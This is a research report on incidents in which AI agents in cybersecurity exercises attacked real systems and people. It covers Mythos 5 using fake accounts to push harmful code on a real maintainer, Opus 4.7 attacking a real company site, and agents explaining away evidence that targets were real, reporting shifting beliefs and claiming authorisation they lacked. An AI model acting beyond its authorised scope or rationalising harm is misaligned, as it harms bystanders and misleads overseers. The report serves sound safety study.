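### A replica of the whole internet

The research model did try to find out whether the internet it reached was real. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished, and the model reached the internet while looking for the machine. It then wrote at length about the question and ran tests.

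Some results suggested that the internet was real, such as a certificate authority's digital fingerprint that exactly matched the genuine one. Others seemed to suggest a simulation. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was too fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, perhaps one with its clock set to a future date.

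This conclusion required a replica accurate enough to reproduce the genuine certificates but flawed enough to be missing a famous folder. The real internet is a simpler explanation for the missing folder and the fast replies, since both occur there. The earlier calculation with ten realistic cues showed that a perfect replica can explain any realistic sign, but is the likely explanation only if its prior probability is high.

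When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that the internet was a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was not a rare mistake. In other replays, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet. The model read this evidence correctly and attacked none of the real targets, but it always then looked for other targets that might be simulated. When asked follow-up questions, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and changed its verdict to "real" in 28% of them.

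Much later in the original run, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays of up to ten actions from that point, so what looked like good judgement was unreliable. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have had about an 82% chance of stopping within 300 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate.

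The few times the model stopped did depend on the evidence. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

### Stronger evidence, same actions

Anthropic used *resampling* to test whether evidence of reality affected Mythos 5's actions as well as its words. The researchers edited the evidence at a point in the transcript, ran the model again from there for five turns, and had another language model grade what it did. They did this at action 58, where Mythos 5 was only exploring, and at action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the package. In some reruns they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and in others signs of a fake one.

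| Evidence at action 67 | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| Signs of a fake system | almost never | about 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no significant effect on what it did. At action 58, too, the model acted outside the exercise roughly 74% to 89% of the time, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun, it wrote that the site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

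The model's behavior did change when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never tried to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results don't prove that Mythos 5 ignored the weaker evidence. The 88% is how often it mentioned that the target might be real, which it could do while thinking that unlikely. A change in belief also shouldn't change what an agent does unless it crosses the agent's threshold for stopping. But the threshold would have to be very high to explain these results. Under the precaution formula, an agent that stops only when it is 95% sure of causing harm treats a needless stop as 19 times as bad as the harm.

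### A 5% risk that shrank under questioning

At action 81, researchers interrupted a replay and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%, citing what it took to be a fake certificate and a simulated clock. They then asked why it was going ahead when it had said it would not take this step against a real target. The model replied that the 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the correct figure was 1% to 2% or less.

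The agent seems to have adjusted its belief to suit its plan. It had received a question but no new evidence about the target. By Bayes' rule, lowering its probability that the target was real from 5% to 2% would have required evidence 2.6 times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet, and lowering it to 1% would have required evidence 5.2 times as likely.

The lower figure would not have justified the plan anyway. The precaution formula gives the following limits.

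| Probability that the target is real | Stop if the harm avoided is more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the cost of stopping |
| 2% | 49 times |
| 1% | 99 times |

Going ahead would put harmful software on strangers' computers if the target was real. Most people would consider that more than 99 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished, which would have been the result of stopping if the target was simulated.

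Mythos 5's one better argument was that opening an account did no harm and that it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check. Postponing a decision is sensible if a later check can still change it. But the later the researchers paused the transcript to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the less often it acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

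Its answer at action 81 was fairly typical. Across the transcript, whenever Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

### Opus 4.7 asked the wrong question

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website even though its reasoning described the site and its users as real. It couldn't find the secret text on its assigned target, so it searched more widely and found the company, whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because of the name and because it could reach the site from the exercise network.

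That second reason was weak, because a live company website was evidence that the network was not sealed. On an open network, the model could have reached almost any site in the world, so being able to reach this one had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would have been a good reason on a sealed network, where someone would have had to put the site there deliberately. The matching name was also weak evidence, because an invented company name can easily match a real one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in a test by the same partner, OpenAI's models also broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company.

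Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked Opus 4.7 what the system was. On average, it gave a 47% probability to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. Given these probabilities, it should have stopped if attacking an unrelated company was more than three times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. When asked directly whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

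Resampling confirmed that permission mattered more to this model than reality did.

| Information added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

With the notice in place, most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. Opus 4.7 would usually respect a refusal, but in replays it raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. A better estimate of whether the internet was real would not have helped it.

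### Real websites and "simulated" people

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

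In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In August, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis until then had given "a mixed picture".

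AISI and Anthropic both published further work on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports AISI's experiments in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently argued, with invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

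The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes experiments in which researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model's faulty arguments always favoured "simulated" over "real". A model that honestly thought simulations were common would also make more mistakes in that direction, but it could simply say that they were common and would not need invalid arguments about the particular people it was dealing with.

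Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the original transcripts. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the probability that Mythos 5 would begin the attack fell from 83% to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack had started, the model abandoned it in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. In its reasoning, the model described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other users in the same conversation as real.

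A warning before the attack worked in Anthropic's experiment, but a clear statement in AISI's summary did not. Timing may explain the difference, because AISI's summary also told the model what it had already done, and the model may have treated this as a plan to complete.

### Weighing the explanations

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on its own false instructions, which certainly contributed. If an agent trusts a statement that it has no internet access, it has reason to think anything resembling the internet is simulated. But the statement supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose that 1 exercise in 100 includes a simulated internet and 1 in 1,000 has an accidental connection to the real one. Before looking, the agent should put the probability of a real connection at only 0.1%. Once it has found an internet of some kind, only those two possibilities remain, and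 the probability that it is real rises to 9%. If the agent then sees something that the real internet always has but only one simulation in ten would include, the probability rises to 50%.

False instructions also can't explain why Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated in AISI's test, where internet access was intentional. That makes a habit from training more plausible. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as intended.

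As an earlier calculation showed, an agent whose experience consists almost entirely of tests can read the signs of real use correctly and still think that a test is far more likely. But the separate instances of Mythos 5 had exactly the same training as the one in the incident, and they still called 79% of the outputs evidence of a real system. Training also can't explain why the model's answers changed so much during a single run:

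| Stage of the run | Answers acknowledging a possible effect on real systems |
|---|---|
| Just after it decided to publish the package | up to 88% |
| Action 250 | about 15% |
| When it published the package | close to 0% |
| Just after the second summary | about 40% |

The last row refers to a *compaction*, in which software replaces the earlier text of a long run with a shorter summary. The summary contained no new evidence about the internet, yet the model then acknowledged much more readily that its actions might be real. An earlier compaction had the opposite effect, so the wording of the record may matter as much as its length.

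These changes fit a model that commits to a course of action and then interprets the evidence to suit it. In a separate experiment that also supports this explanation, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", though part of it may simply be that a language model gives more weight to the latest text it has read, whatever that text is about.

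Perhaps the model would have acted the same way whether or not its targets were real. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would work in either case, but none of those steps was harmful. AISI's finding that it attacked after acknowledging harm to real people is better evidence for this. However, a plain statement that the internet was real, if it came early enough, did stop Mythos 5 from publishing its package. And when Anthropic added an instruction that the research model could end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

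Most likely, false instructions and simulated training made "simulation" an easy first guess, and commitment to the task then kept the models from giving up that guess despite the evidence. The models were also under pressure to keep looking. Three of the four in Anthropic's incidents had lost their target or failed to find the secret text on it, and AISI says that errors in some of its own prompts made the agent think its exercise had no legitimate solution.

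### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. A harness is the software that runs an agent. Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but took some comfort from the research model, its most recent, which had stopped on its own.

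In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The replays had shown that the research model's decision to stop might have been luck. Most of the facts of the three incidents stayed the same, and the July account already included Mythos 5's remark that a real attack would not be acceptable. The main difference was that Anthropic had now tested the models' explanations.

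Those tests are limited too, because a model's written reasoning may leave things out and its answers depend on how a question is worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as private. So at least some of its answers can't have been honest reports of a fixed belief.

Other language models did most of the grading, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. If a grader makes the same mistakes in every condition, a large difference between conditions will usually still show, but those mistakes can badly distort a rate close to zero, such as the 1% of outputs that Mythos 5 labelled real.

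One interpretability tool turns a model's internal activity into a written description, which avoids relying on what the model says. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the 19% is hard to interpret, because the tool sometimes invents things and nobody has reported how often it would give such a description if the model had no doubts.

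A second tool detected activity associated with words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences, which is a weak signal. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive by themselves and puts the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling seems a better guide to whether evidence affected the models' actions, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. However, a rerun that starts partway through a transcript keeps everything the model did before that point.

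Apart from AISI's work on its own incident, most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks with broad access to transcripts and staff. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, that report covers AI research at the company and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

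### Can training reduce biased reasoning?

Anthropic also measured biased reasoning in eleven of its models. It built twelve simulated scenarios that tempted a model to explain away a prohibition or a sign that its target was real, and ran each scenario five times per model. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Model | Median score | Approximate mean score |
|---|---|---|
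| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 5 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Five older models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, scored worse than any in the table. By this measure, Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias than most earlier models, although Anthropic considers its incident the most worrying. The score may not capture what matters most during a long run, such as how persistent or capable a model is. But in a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

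These tests are simulated, so a model that says it is in a simulation is right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only in runs where they said this, so the tests don't show what they would do on the real internet if they mistook it for a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

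The best evidence that training can help comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic took a version from midway through its reinforcement learning, with a mean bias score of about 5.2, and continued training it with more *alignment environments*, which are tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. The mean score fell to about 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same midway version, scored about 4.1.

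Anthropic tried early versions of these environments while developing Mythos 5, but left them out of the final model, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Staff also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

This kind of task rewards a model for giving up at the right time but does not directly teach it to weigh evidence about its surroundings. If such tasks account for much of the improvement, much of the biased reasoning probably came from the pressure to finish. But the environments varied, and Anthropic has not reported which ones led to the improvement.
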